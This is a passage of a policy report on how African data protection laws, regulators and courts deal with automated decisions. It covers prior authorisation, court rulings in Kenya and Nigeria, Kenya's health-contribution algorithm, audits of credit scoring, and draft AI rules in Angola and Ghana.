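The Democratic Republic of Congo's rule suits automated decisions better because it covers large-scale profiling directly. The country's Digital Code also requires approval for processing sensitive or children's data, for video surveillance and for transfers abroad. A digital lender that plans to score thousands of applicants would need approval in advance, even if an employee confirmed each decision, because the rule applies to the profiling regardless of who makes the decision. However, a small lender might argue that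 its profiling isn't large-scale, and the rule does not cover automated decisions that involve no profiling.

### Senegal's figures

Figures from Senegal show how much paperwork such a system produces. Organisations there file declarations to inform the regulator about processing, and requests for authorisation to get permission for it. In a quarterly report released in May or June 2026, the regulator said it had processed 286 declarations and 31 requests for authorisation, so only about one filing in ten was a request for permission. It had issued 27 authorisations.

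These figures don't establish the regulator's approval rate. The 27 approvals equal 87% of the requests, but some may be for requests from an earlier quarter. The other four requests were not necessarily refused, since the regulator may still have been considering them or the applicants may have withdrawn them. Even a high approval rate would be hard to interpret. The regulator might barely read the files, or applicants might fix problems before they apply because they expect it to read them.

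The totals also don't show how many of the systems make decisions about people. But the regulator can use filings to find out about processing that nobody has complained about.

Filings also let a regulator limit what a system is used for. Algeria's regulator confirmed in 2026 that employers who record attendance by fingerprint must notify it, inform their employees and use the fingerprints only for attendance. If an employer later let software use those records to select people for dismissal, its notification would not cover that use. The regulator could prove this by comparing the notification with what the employer did.

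### Angola and Uganda

In 2026 Angola's regulator fined a technology company US$505,000 and a digital centre US$112,000. Tech Hive Advisory says only that they failed to meet key data protection obligations, and does not mention automated decisions. The regulator can authorise automated decisions, so it could in principle fine a company for making them without permission.

In the same period, Uganda's regulator dismissed a complaint against the national identity authority, ruling that nobody can use the right of access to obtain another person's data. That case did not concern an automated decision either.

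### Approval compared with enforcement afterwards

The main advantage of requiring approval in advance is that the regulator can find a problem before the first automated decision. The South African regulator issued its notice to the justice department about 20 months after the attack, and its notice to the college more than three and a half years after the email. In 20 months, a lender that refuses 600 applications each working day would refuse about 250,000.

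Approval also spares the borrower from having to discover that software made the decision, because the controller has to describe its own system.

The first weakness of approval in advance is that controllers may fail to file. In 2026 Mali's regulator spent part of its special session on overdue files discussing undeclared processing. The lenders most likely to break the rules are probably the least likely to apply, so a regulator that reviews only the applications it receives will mostly examine the more careful lenders.

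Staff also have to be able to judge the applications they receive. Without technical help, they may be unable to tell whether a lender reviews refusals and tests its model for bias as it claims. Scoring models also change, so an approval can end up covering a model no longer in use unless the lender has to apply again after each change. Senegal's 31 requests in a quarter amount to about ten a month. If 30 lenders each retrained a model monthly and applied again every time, the number of requests would roughly quadruple.

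Enforcement after the event can address what a system did, such as how many people it refused and why. Approval in advance cannot replace that enforcement, but it can make it easier to start, because a regulator can find an unapproved lender by comparing the apps available with its register.

In South Africa, failing to notify the regulator of processing that needs prior authorisation is itself an offence, so the regulator can fine an organisation without first giving it a grace period to comply. A scoring company that failed to apply for authorisation could therefore face an immediate fine, but a lender that used its scores to refuse people in breach of section 71 could not.

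## What courts have decided

Judges in Kenya and Nigeria have ordered a company to destroy biometric data, suspended a medical platform and made a bank repay money that software took from a student's account. Kenyan judges have also limited what the data protection regulator can do. The judges do not appear to have based any of these rulings on an automated-decision clause.

### Worldcoin

Worldcoin offered Kenyans cryptocurrency worth about 7,000 shillings ($50) to have their irises and faces scanned by a device called the Orb. In August 2023 five civil society organisations, including the Katiba Institute and the Law Society of Kenya, took the companies behind the project to court. Kenya's data protection regulator supported the organisations. It had told the companies in June 2022 to restrict their processing, but their lawyers replied in September that the companies would carry on.

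In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya found that the companies had started collecting personal data without valid registration or a proper impact assessment, and had sent the data abroad unlawfully. She also ruled that people had not consented freely, because the companies had paid them. These breaches violated the right to privacy in Article 31 of the Constitution. On 5 May 2025 she gave the companies seven days to destroy the data under the regulator's supervision. She also barred them from collecting more without an adequate impact assessment, or by paying for consent in cryptocurrency.

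The judgment's list of the twelve sections of the Data Protection Act that the judge interpreted does not include section 35, which covers automated decisions. But her reasoning on consent strengthens the case against lenders that make automated scoring a condition of a loan.

Her ruling on who may sue could matter even more. The companies argued that the organisations should have complained to the regulator first. The judge held that they couldn't, because section 56 allows complaints only from people whose own data are at stake, but that the Constitution lets anyone sue in the public interest. A consumer group could therefore challenge a lender's automated refusals as a violation of privacy without first finding a refused applicant, though it would still need evidence of how the lender makes decisions.

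The judge refused one request, which was to order the authorities to issue guidelines on the commercial use of personal data. She accepted that the regulator was already working on the matter. A court might also refuse a request to order better guidance on section 35.

The regulator confirmed the deletion in January 2026, about eight months after the deadline, although the companies may have deleted the data earlier. The Katiba Institute credited the regulator with ensuring full compliance. The court had relied on the regulator to do this because a judge has no staff to inspect a company's servers.

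### Safaricom

On 13 May 2026 Justice Bahati Mwamuye ordered the phone company Safaricom to pay 9.9 million shillings (about $76,000) to 11 subscribers. According to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Court Kills ‘Rogue Employee’ Defence In Landmark Data Breach Ruling* (2026), Safaricom employees had taken customers' betting histories, mobile-money records and locations in 2018 and 2019 and sold them to betting companies.

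CIPIT's case summary, *Austine Taabu Musungu & 10 others vs Safaricom PLC*, explains that Safaricom blamed the employees, but the judge rejected this defence because Article 31 requires the company itself to protect the data. The case concerned security and privacy and did not involve a decision made by software. But the judge also held that people can claim for distress and stigma without proving a financial loss, which would help a refused loan applicant who cannot show what the refusal cost her.

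Each of the 11 subscribers received 900,000 shillings. The breach affected about 11.5 million people, and the judge declined to set up a compensation fund for the rest. Amnesty Kenya notes that most of them will get nothing from the ruling and that many never knew about the breach. Paying everyone affected even 1,000 shillings would have cost Safaricom 11.5 billion shillings, more than a thousand times what it has to pay. A lender that wrongly refuses thousands of people could likewise pay little in compensation if only a few sue.

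### An AI-assisted radiology platform

Rology Medical Kenya linked Kenyan hospitals to radiologists in other countries. Four officials of the Kenya Association of Radiologists sued, alleging that the company sent patients' scans abroad without consent and ran an AI-assisted platform without proper oversight. In 2026 Justice Patricia Nyaudi suspended the company's operations until it registers and complies with the data protection and digital health laws, according to The Standard's *Court blocks Rology operations over health data compliance failures*. She also ordered the health ministry and the medical council to cancel any approvals they had given Rology to handle patients' records.

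Of the Kenyan cases, this one comes closest to a ruling on AI, but the parties disagreed about what the AI did. Mwanaspoti's *Court freezes AI-powered radiology platform over patient safety, privacy fears* reports that Rology denied using AI to make diagnoses. Rology said its software matched scans with radiologists abroad, and Kenyan radiologists checked the reports before hospitals received them.

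The judge did not have to settle that dispute, because she relied on the company's lack of registration and on the medical council's failure to supervise it. She would have had to settle it to apply section 35, which covers only solely automated decisions. The section might have applied if software had produced the reports and the Kenyan radiologists had merely clicked "confirm", but not if they really read the scans.

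Two of her findings would help people challenge other automated systems. She held that a court can step in before any patient proves an injury, and she rejected the argument that the radiologists should have gone to the data protection regulator first.

The suspension also had drawbacks. Rology said it had served more than 60,000 patients and supported 40 public health facilities, in a country short of radiologists. The people who sued represent a profession that competes with Rology. Their complaint may still be valid, but groups with a commercial interest may choose different targets than a regulator would.

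### Compensation orders in doubt

A patient at Nutrihealth, a Kenyan clinic, undressed for an ultrasound in May 2023 and afterwards noticed a camera pointing at the examination table. The regulator ordered the clinic to remove the camera and pay her 1.25 million shillings. On 12 November 2026, Justice W.F. Andayi overturned the payment order because the regulator had decided the complaint without a hearing, Rijo reports. The order to remove the camera still stands, and the complaint returns to the regulator on 21 January 2027.

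The judge also questioned whether the regulator can award compensation. Section 65 of the Act gives people a right to compensation but does not specify who decides whether they suffered damage. The regulator's power to order payment comes from a 2021 regulation. The judge left the validity of that regulation to a separate case, in which the Attorney General could be heard.

The judgment does not cancel the regulator's other compensation orders, of which there were 184 by January 2026, and the regulation remains in force. But any company that receives an order now has another reason to appeal. If a court strikes the regulation down, complainants will have to sue for damages, and few would do that for the 50,000 shillings that each complainant won from the flower company. The regulator could still impose fines, but the money would not go to the person harmed.

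Companies were already appealing, with mixed results. The cases in the table come from Rijo, summaries by MZIZI Africa, and two press reports: Business Daily's *Moja Expressway loses appeal in use of former employee’s image* and Mwananchi's *Court halts Sh700,000 payout in patient data breach case against Malibu Pharmacy*.

| Company | Subject of the complaint | Compensation ordered (shillings) | What the High Court did |
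|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Watch, November 2024 | Using people's data without consent to recover debts | 300,000 to each of three people | Upheld the order |
| Metropolis Star Lab, June 2025 | A privacy violation | Not given | Set the ruling aside |
| Premier Credit, June 2025 | Repeated promotional messages | 700,000 | Set the order aside |
| Moja Expressway | Using a former employee's image in promotions | 500,000 | Upheld the order |
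| Malibu Pharmacy | A patient's medical data | 700,000 | Suspended payment until it decides the appeal |
| Nutrihealth, November 2026 | The camera in the examination room | 1.25 million | Set the order aside and sent the complaint back |

The regulator lost three of these cases largely because of how it had handled the complaints. In the Metropolis case, it had not shared its investigation reports or tried mediation, according to MZIZI Africa. *Legal Boundaries of Data Commissioner’s Enforcement Powers* (2025), an article by the law firm CM Advocates, treats that judgment as confirming that the regulator must follow fair procedure. MZIZI Africa reports that the judge in the Premier Credit case found the whole process fundamentally flawed.

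A ruling on automated decisions would be harder to defend on appeal because the regulator would have to show the lender its technical findings and consider the reply within 90 days. In the High Court of Kenya case *Mulla Pride Limited v Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* (2025), the regulator stated that in 2022 it had received numerous complaints about digital lenders and had not handled them because they fell outside the 90-day period. Some of the thousands of complaints that ended without a determination may have ended for the same reason.

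The Mulla Pride judgment also lists the seven sections of the Act that the regulator cited in its enforcement notice to the lender. Section 35 is not among them, although the regulator had been asking about the lender's compliance for ten months.

### Who has to go to the regulator first

Tech Hive Advisory reports that a Kenyan court has also ruled that the regulator can decide complaints and impose fines but cannot decide whether someone has violated the Constitution. The regulator's compensation orders therefore have to be based on a breach of the Act. Someone who claims that an automated refusal violated her constitutional right to equality, for example, has to go to court.

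But she may not be able to go there directly. Dennis Ndururi brought a petition claiming that IBM and his former employer Twiga Foods had illegally used his image around the world. In March 2025 the Employment and Labour Relations Court struck out the petition because he had not used the appeal procedure in section 64 of the Act, according to MZIZI Africa.

The Worldcoin claimants avoided this problem because their own data were not involved. A campaign group may therefore find it easier to get a Kenyan court to consider automated lending than an applicant refused by the software would.

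### Automated loan recovery in Nigeria

The Nigerian judgment against a bank over automated loan recovery, *Agboola v Fidelity Bank*, comes closest to the subject of automated-decision clauses. It concerns the Global Standing Instruction (GSI), which Nigeria's central bank introduced in 2020 to recover overdue loans. Techpoint Africa's *Lagos high court ruling puts Nigeria’s automated loan recovery process on trial* (2026) explains how it works:

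1. A borrower signs a mandate that allows her lender to use the GSI.
2. If she falls behind, the lender triggers the GSI through Nigeria's interbank payment system.
3. Other banks must then debit accounts linked to her Bank Verification Number, which identifies her across all banks.
4. A bank that fails to act on a trigger faces a fine of ₦100,000 each time.

On 19 April 2025, Fidelity Bank took the entire balance of ₦11,922.41 from the account of Esther Agboola, a law student. The bank claimed she owed money to NIRSAL Microfinance Bank under a COVID-19 relief scheme. She said she had never taken a loan. According to TheNigeriaLawyer, the bank could not produce a loan agreement or a GSI mandate from her.

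On 12 February 2026, the High Court of Lagos State ordered the bank to refund her, pay ₦2 million in damages and ₦300,000 in costs, and stop using her account to recover the alleged loan. She had asked for ₦50 million.

Osun Defender's *Court Fines Fidelity Bank For Deducting COVID-19 Loan From Customer’s Bank Account* reports that the judge applied sections 24 and 25 of the Data Protection Act, on fair, accurate and lawful processing, and section 37 of the Constitution, which protects privacy. The judge did not apply the Act's automated-decision clause, which is also numbered section 37.

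Agboola would have had a good argument under the automated-decision clause. The bank's own lawyer said it had debited her account automatically, and losing all the money in it was a significant effect. Without the mandate, the bank could not have relied on the exceptions for contract or consent. It might have argued that the central bank's rules authorised the debit, but the exception for legal authorisation requires a written law with safeguards.

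She won without relying on the clause because the general rules required the bank to prove that the debt was real, and it couldn't. If she had relied on the clause, she would have had to argue about whether the decision was solely automated. The judge also criticised the bank for giving her no notice, explanation or chance to challenge the loan before the debit, so the general duty of fairness gave her some of the protection that the clause is meant to provide.

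That route would be harder for someone who is refused a loan, because a lender usually has no duty to lend, whereas a bank has to justify taking a customer's money. The applicant could use the accuracy rule if the lender relied on a false record, but not if the model produced an unfair result from correct data.

The order also leaves the GSI in place for everyone else. Fidelity Bank lost about ₦2.3 million over one debit, and refusing a trigger can cost a bank ₦100,000. On those figures, a bank saves money by obeying every trigger unless more than about one in 23 leads to a lawsuit like Agboola's. The lender that triggers the GSI also agrees to cover other banks' losses from improper use of the system, although that may not protect a bank from its own mistakes. The central bank could change this incentive by letting banks check for a mandate before they debit an account.

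Other recent Nigerian judgments concern more familiar problems. In September 2025 a Lagos judge ordered Guaranty Trust Bank to pay a customer ₦5 million for altering and deleting entries in her bank statements, TheNigeriaLawyer reports.

### South African public bodies against the regulator

Public bodies in South Africa have challenged the regulator's large fines in court instead of paying them, Mzekandaba reports. The regulator has also lost an appeal in its dispute with the education department over publishing matric (school-leaving exam) results, according to the news site ITWeb. The department's R5 million fine comes from the same dispute. If a department gets an enforcement notice overturned in court, it may also avoid the fine for ignoring that notice.

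The case did not test section 71, South Africa's automated-decision clause, because publishing a pupil's result is not a decision made by software. But it shows that a department with lawyers and public money can delay even the regulator's largest fine for a long time. An agency accused of using software to refuse social grants could do the same.

### Can courts do the regulators' work?

Courts can act against the government, but their orders may not last. In December 2025 the Consumers Federation of Kenya and others challenged a health agreement between Kenya and the United States, partly because of its provisions on sharing health data. JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* (2025) reports that the High Court suspended the agreement's implementation. In October 2026 the Court of Appeal lifted the suspension while the dispute continues, according to allAfrica, because the suspension could have disrupted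 treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. A benefits agency could make a similar argument if a court suspended the software that chooses who gets paid.

Courts can also be slow. The Worldcoin case took about 20 months and Agboola's took about 10, whereas Kenya's regulator must decide a complaint within 90 days.

The cost of going to court may be less of a barrier than it seems. Organisations brought the Worldcoin case, and the radiologists had their association's support, but a prison inmate, Erastus Ngura Odhiambo, also won a case that affects the whole phone industry. He objected to phone companies giving customers' numbers to other people after a period without use. JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* (2026) reports that on 19 March 2026 Justice Lawrence Mugambi barred the companies from doing this without consent.

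Unlike Odhiambo, a refused loan applicant often cannot describe the practice she wants to challenge, but a court could help her by ordering disclosure. In June 2026, Nigeria's Federal High Court ordered Guaranty Trust Holding Company to stop sending marketing messages to a man who was not a customer and to reveal where it had got his data, according to Nairametrics (2026). A refused applicant could ask for a similar order requiring the lender to reveal whether an employee had reviewed her application.

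## Studies of automated decisions in use and of the people affected

Since October 2024, software has set health insurance contributions for millions of Kenyans. Journalists who rebuilt its formula found that it overestimates the income of most of the poorest households. The evidence on private lenders is much weaker because outsiders rarely see lenders' records of the people they refused.

### Maps of where software decides

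In 2024 CIPIT published a survey of automated systems across Africa. Kaaniru and Orero, in *The Applications, Challenges and Regulation of Automated Decision-Making (ADM) in Africa*, compiled it from articles, reports, websites and blogs. Two of the public systems they describe make decisions that matter a great deal to the people concerned:

- **School places in Gauteng, South Africa.** The education department assigns pupils to schools with a system that Kaaniru and Orero call fully automated. It takes account of how close a pupil is to each school, among other factors.
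- **Affordable housing in Kenya.** The government's Boma Yangu portal builds a credit profile of each applicant. It draws on phone metadata, psychometric data, social networks, email, utility and telecoms records, and credit agencies.

Both descriptions are second-hand, the first from a 2020 legal paper and the second from a 2022 post on a law blog. Kaaniru and Orero acknowledge that their information on particular systems was "anecdotal and limited", because governments and companies do not publish such information. Their survey therefore can't show how many applicants a system turns down, or whether an official checks its choices. Their definition also covers software that only supports a decision, so the examples range from Fuliza, a Safaricom product that lent 245 billion shillings in 2020, to a service that matches farmers with tractors.

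The survey's count of automated-decision clauses is unreliable too. Kaaniru and Orero find such clauses in about 36 of 40 African data protection laws, but their list includes Chad, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt and Seychelles, which they earlier say have none. It also includes Tunisia, where Djeffal found no such clause.

CIPIT's 2023 brief found no recorded scrutiny of the Kenyan housing system under the country's rules on automated decisions.

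### Kenya's health contributions

Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) charges informal workers 2.75% of their household income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month. Few of them have payslips, so SHA's software predicts their income from 43 variables, such as the roof material, the type of toilet and whether the household owns a radio.

For Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026), journalists from three newsrooms reconstructed the model. SHA ignored their request for details of the model until Kenya's ombudsman ordered it to respond. In November 2025, SHA released the formula and the list of variables, but not their weights.

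The journalists then obtained the government survey of 17,000 households that SHA had used to train its model. They fitted the same kind of model, a linear regression, to 80% of the households and compared its predictions for the other 20% with the survey's estimates of what those households consumed.

Lighthouse Reports found that the reconstructed model overestimated 80% of the poorest households and underestimated more than 60% of the wealthiest. Of the households in the poorest 40%, the model placed 39% above that group. It explained 66% of the variation in consumption among urban households and 46% among rural ones.

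These errors follow from how regression works. Suppose two families both have electricity and a radio and match on everything else the model uses, but one has twice the income of the other. The model predicts the same income for both, typical of households like theirs. That figure is too high for the poorer family and too low for the richer one.

Poor families who share features with better-off ones are therefore overcharged the most. The survey included an elderly farming couple in Murang'a County who sometimes skipped meals. The model would charge them more than 2.5 times the correct amount, partly because they had a covered toilet and a radio and the head of the household had completed a year of vocational school.

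The reconstruction may differ from the real system, since SHA could have adjusted its model in ways it did not disclose. Applicants also fill in the SHA form themselves, and their answers may be less accurate than those in the survey. But academics at three universities reviewed the work, and consultants who had studied SHA's own model reached a similar conclusion before the launch. Their report, described in Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026), called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". When the journalists tested the changes the consultants had proposed, the share of low-income households in the correct payment band fell from 54% to 47%.

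Lighthouse Reports did not compare the model with other ways of setting contributions. Under the previous scheme, informal workers paid a flat 500 shillings a month, so a poor household that SHA now charges 300 is better off.

SHA replied that most informal households pay little. *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* (Bosire) reports the shares in the first two columns below. The third column shows the monthly income each contribution implies at 2.75%.

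| Monthly contribution (shillings) | Share of informal households | Implied household income (shillings) |
|---|---|---|
| 300–500 | 45% | Up to about 18,200 |
| 501–850 | 47% | About 18,200–30,900 |
| 1,001–3,499 | 7.1% | About 36,400–127,200 |
| Above 3,500 | 0.4% | Above 127,300 |

These figures do not refute the criticism, because a household can be in a low band and still pay too much. Africa Uncensored describes an imaginary couple who earn 11,000 shillings a month but whose predicted income is 18,500. They would pay about 509 shillings instead of 303, and SHA would count them among the 92% who pay 850 or less.

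### Leaving the poor to appeal

The designers knew that the model would make mistakes and had to choose which kind to reduce. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told Africa Uncensored that the government chose to assess wealthy households correctly, even if that meant overcharging more poor ones. Khaoya argued that poor households can appeal if they are charged too much, while rich households will never report that they are paying too little.

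By that reasoning, the system's fairness depends on the appeal, which works only if people know about it, manage to use it and reach someone who can change the result. Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay while pregnant, tried SHA's automated appeal line. It rejected her appeal without giving a reason, according to Lighthouse Reports.

If no employee looked at Atieno's appeal, section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act may also let her ask for a new decision that is not based solely on automated processing. SHA could rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, but that exception requires safeguards, and an appeal that software rejects without giving reasons is a poor safeguard.

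One rejected appeal can't show how the system usually works. SHA says anyone can request a review and get a prompt response, and that it is simplifying the process. In its reply, as Bosire reports it, SHA does not say how many people have appealed or how many succeeded, which would be the best test of Khaoya's argument.

In August 2024, before the scheme's launch, lawyers for Mutua Mutuku, a Kenyan, wrote to the health minister to ask for its impact assessment, allAfrica reported. They also questioned its planned use of automated decisions to assess household income.

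A wrong assessment can have severe consequences, because hospitals may turn away people who do not pay. Africa Uncensored reports that more than 20 million people have registered with SHA but only about 5 million pay regularly. The formula may not be the main reason, since some people could not afford even a correct contribution and others may not trust the scheme.

### Fraud checks on South African doctors

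In South Africa, an independent panel analysed real decisions that medical schemes (private health insurers) made when investigating doctors and other health workers for fraud, waste and abuse. SAnews' *Report finds racial bias in medical schemes* (2025) reports that the panel's data came from Discovery Health, Medscheme and GEMS and covered 2012 to June 2019.

The panel found that black practitioners were significantly more likely to face an adverse finding. In 2018, Medscheme was 6.5 times as likely to find black anaesthetists guilty as their white colleagues, according to Jacaranda FM's *Report finds racial bias by medical schemes*. That ratio may not hold for other professions, years or companies. The panel's chair called the ratios "highly probable indicators of discrimination" but not scientific certainties. The schemes' industry body, the BHF, rejected the findings as "fundamentally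 flawed", according to Jacaranda FM's *BHF rejects report, denies racial bias by medical schemes*.

It is uncertain how much of the difference came from software. In its interim findings, the panel could not tell whether AI had contributed to the bias. Two of the three schemes rented their software from an international provider and could not explain how it worked. The news site Medical Brief reported that the health minister said in 2025 it was unknown whether the algorithms had changed since 2019.

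A South African practitioner who wanted to use section 71 would face the same difficulty, because she would first have to establish what the software did.

### Audits of credit scoring

TechCabal cites a July 2025 study in the *Advanced Research Journal* that audited ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. At one Nigerian lender, the approval rate was reportedly 23% lower for women than for men, although women repaid better. The figure is too poorly documented to use as evidence.

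TechCabal does not name the study's authors or the lender, or explain how the researchers got access to records that lenders usually keep secret. The size of the gap is also unclear. If the lender approved 60% of men, a rate 23% lower would be about 46%, but a rate 23 percentage points lower would be 37%.

A stronger audit needs the lender's own records. An American study, Goel (2025), used a lending platform's records of about 80,000 personal loans. It found that loans to women were more profitable than loans to men because the platform's model overestimated women's risk and so gave men relatively favourable prices.

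Refusals are harder to audit than prices because a lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Making Data Work for Women* describes audits in India, Mexico and Colombia that found lenders had rejected many women who should have received loans.

The closest African evidence comes from CGAP, an organisation that promotes financial inclusion. AB Bank Zambia added gender to the scorecard for its small loans and lent to more women without exceeding the risk it already accepted. This suggests that, under the old scorecard, the bank had been refusing some women who would have repaid. But the evidence comes from a single bank that wanted to lend to more women, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

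CGAP's *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (2024) also argues that women face a higher bar for approval, because women who get loans repay better on average than men. Averages alone do not establish this. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with more than a 20% risk of default. If most of the women it accepts have a 5% risk and most of the men a 15% risk, the women will repay better even though the bar is the same. To test for a higher bar, an auditor would have to compare repayment by men and women close to the cut-off.

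Fintech lenders report that women get fewer and smaller loans than men, according to *Mindsets and Management* (2025). Scoring may contribute to that gap, but so may differences in who owns a phone and who applies.

Public data only partly make up for lenders' secrecy. In *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) write that no public African data set on loan defaults has comparable information on protected groups. They instead used a survey from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda to build a model that predicts who has a bank account, rather than who defaults on a loan.

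The model starts with a simple scorecard that is easy to explain, then adds a machine-learning correction that is hard to explain. To measure how explainable each prediction is, the researchers divide the scorecard's probability by the sum of that probability and the size of the correction. They class a prediction as driven by machine learning if the result is below 0.7. The share of such predictions was 18 percentage points higher for rural people than for urban people, and 32 points higher for people with primary education or less than for those with more. It was nearly the same for men and women.

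If a lender's model behaved this way, rural applicants would find it harder to get a useful explanation. But the measure produces some of the gap. Suppose two people have the same correction, 0.05, and the scorecard gives one a probability of 0.60 and the other 0.10. The first person's result is 0.60 ÷ 0.65, or 0.92, which counts as fully explainable. The second person's is 0.10 ÷ 0.15, or 0.67, which counts as driven by machine learning. Groups with few bank accounts will therefore tend to get low results even if their corrections are no larger than other groups'. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge this link between the score and the measure.

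### Asking companies what their software does

*Testing the transparency gap in AI and data protection* (Davis and Hunter, 2022) describes how two South African researchers tested the law by using their own rights. They asked 14 leading companies in finance, retail and e-commerce how each company used AI to profile them. At least one member of the research team was a customer of each company.

Nearly a third of the companies never replied, and only half gave a substantive answer. The financial companies generally confirmed that they used automated processing, but their answers were too vague for the researchers to learn what that processing had done with their own information. One major bank sent the request to its fraud department, and another briefly passed it to human resources.

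The sample was only 14 companies, so "nearly a third" means about four. The test also took place soon after the regulator's enforcement powers began in July 2021, and companies may have improved since. But the researchers worked for an advisory firm and knew which laws to cite, so an ordinary customer might have got less.

Davis and Hunter asked about profiling in general and did not challenge a particular refusal, so their test does not show whether a company would provide human review. CIPIT's 2023 brief cites the same test as evidence that the rules on automated decisions have had little effect in practice, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence on this point.

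### Inside Nairobi's credit-scoring companies

*Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) is a study of the people who build credit scores in Kenya. Mwesigwa spent nine months in Nairobi in 2025, observed four start-ups and interviewed 30 people, most of whom worked in data science or finance.

Several start-ups collected data by reading the text messages on borrowers' phones. Kenyans get a message after each mobile-money transaction, so software can reconstruct much of a person's financial history from these messages. A product manager at a bank described apps that "snoop" on this information once the user grants permission.

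The first scoring rules were often guesses, because a new lender has no repayment records to learn from. One start-up, which the researchers call Moonshot, assumed that people with a lot of money moving through their accounts would repay small loans. Only about 20% did. The company concluded that such people did not mind small penalties and often owed money to five or six lenders at once.

Moonshot at first only sorted applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default, but its software now sets an individual credit limit for each person. Two people might each be able to repay 20,000 shillings, but the software offers one of them less because of something in her past behaviour.

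This practice makes automated-decision clauses harder to use. The second customer gets a loan, so she has no refusal to challenge, and she may never learn that the software could have offered her 20,000. If she complained, the lender could argue that a smaller loan does not affect her significantly.

Another problem is that many lenders identify borrowers by phone number, but phone companies have given unused numbers to new customers, the practice that Odhiambo challenged in court. One interviewee described a number that had belonged to six or seven people, most of whom had taken digital loans. A new owner could get a poor score because of strangers' debts. She could use her right to correct inaccurate data, but only if she found out where the mistake came from.

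The interviewees worked in lending, data, consulting, policy and investment. Their accounts are good evidence of how companies build scores, but not of how many borrowers know about the Data Protection Act or what people do after a refusal. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite earlier research which found that borrowers change SIM cards or take out new loans to manage their debts. Someone refused by one app may likewise try another rather than wait up to 90 days for the regulator.

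### Why the complaints look different

Few of these problems appear in the complaints to Kenya's data protection regulator. Dawan Africa reported that the regulator had received 9,061 complaints by January 2026. The known cases against lenders mostly concern harassment, marketing and disclosure.

Some harassment complaints may arise from a reassigned phone number. In the ODPC's Tumacash case, Maina denied taking the loan. A previous owner of his number could have taken it, though the ruling does not establish this.

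The health scheme also suggests that not knowing software made the decision does not fully explain why people do not complain. Kenyans who register with SHA answer the questions themselves and then see the amount they must pay. Many have criticised the formula on social media, and some have mocked questions such as the one about iron roofs. Yet none of the Kenyan data protection rulings discussed earlier concerns a health contribution.

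People may not think of an unaffordable contribution as a data protection matter, and SHA's own appeal is the more obvious place to start. They can also press politicians to abolish the means test for everyone, whereas a request under section 35 can change only one person's result. In July 2026 President William Ruto announced plans to abandon Kenya's means-tested model of university funding. Senator Boni Khalwale then urged him to scrap SHA as well, according to allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026).

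## Options for governing AI where enforcement is weak

African governments are trying several ways to regulate AI with limited staff and money. Angola and Ghana have drafted AI rules for their data protection laws. A Kenyan senator proposed a separate AI law with its own commissioner, and Kenya's Central Bank already controls digital lenders through licences. All of these options require someone to examine what the software does, and they differ mainly in who must examine it and what happens if no one does.

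### Adding AI rules to data protection law

Software that makes decisions about people needs data about them, so a government can regulate much of it by amending its existing data protection law. TechCabal reported that analysts at the Future of Privacy Forum call this a "backdoor" to AI regulation and see it as typical of Africa's second wave of digital reform.

The Future of Privacy Forum's own survey of seven countries shows a more mixed picture. Only Angola's draft has a section on AI, though Ghana's Bill covers AI along with other new technologies. Nigeria's two amendment bills concern local offices for social media companies and registration for app developers. Kenya's proposals are mostly about procedure, and Botswana and Seychelles replaced older laws that were hard to apply. The approach is common partly because there are few alternatives. The Forum found no AI-specific law in Africa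 that guides the use of high-risk systems.

**Angola.** The data protection regulator opened a consultation on its draft in March 2025. These are the articles that matter most for automated decisions:

- Article 23 covers credit. A lender would need consent to process credit and solvency data, and would have to explain its algorithm and criteria. If it refused someone because of a credit report, it would have to tell her, name the report's source and give her access to it.
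- Article 33 gives people a right not to be subject to automated or *semi-automated* decisions that have legal effects.
- Article 37 lets people ask for an explanation of an AI system's decision, challenge it and demand that a human take part.
- Article 38 requires organisations to tell users that a service uses AI, if this is not obvious, and to manage their data in ways that prevent discrimination.

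Article 33 covers "semi-automated" decisions, so it could apply even though an employee spent four seconds confirming the refusal of the market trader's loan. But it covers only decisions with legal effects, and a lender could argue, as in Senegal, that refusing a loan has none. It also makes exceptions for contracts and explicit consent. Article 23 would help the trader more, because the lender would have to tell her about the unpaid debt on her record without being asked. A lender might still avoid that duty by arguing that a score built from phone data is not a credit report.

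Angola's regulator would find some of the draft's rules easier to enforce than others. Its staff could check whether a lender sends refusal notices by reading a sample of them. Judging whether an explanation matches the algorithm would be harder, because it takes technical skill and the draft lets controllers protect trade secrets. Even the simpler rule may be poorly monitored, since Kenya also requires written notices and no figures show how many lenders send them.

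The Forum still described the Angolan text as a draft in March 2026. Parliament rejected a different amendment to the data protection law that June. According to allAfrica's *Angola* (2026), the opposition party UNITA had proposed it to widen access to electoral data, and the ruling party objected that it would expose voters' sensitive information. The vote therefore doesn't indicate whether the AI draft will pass.

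Ghana's communications ministry introduced its Data Protection Bill on 17 October 2025 and took comments until 28 November. The bill would require automated decisions to be explainable, open to challenge and subject to human oversight. It would also require organisations to use privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods of analysing data while revealing less about individuals.

The 2012 Act did more than require notification of automated decisions, contrary to what the Forum writes. Its larger fault is the contract exemption, which excludes people who were refused loans. If the final text keeps that exemption, the new rights may do little for borrowers.

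The Bill would also weaken a safeguard by removing the 2012 Act's requirement that a minister sign a certificate to validate a national security exemption. A security agency that uses software to pick out suspects could then claim the exemption without a minister's signature.

The Forum thought Ghana could adopt the Bill as early as 2026. But in December, six MPs proposed amending the 2012 Act to restrict transfers of medical data abroad, according to The New Statesman's *Ghanaian MPs propose bill to restrict medical data transfers* (2026). MPs would be unlikely to propose amending an Act that Parliament had already replaced, so the old clause is almost certainly still in force.

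### What this route can and cannot reach

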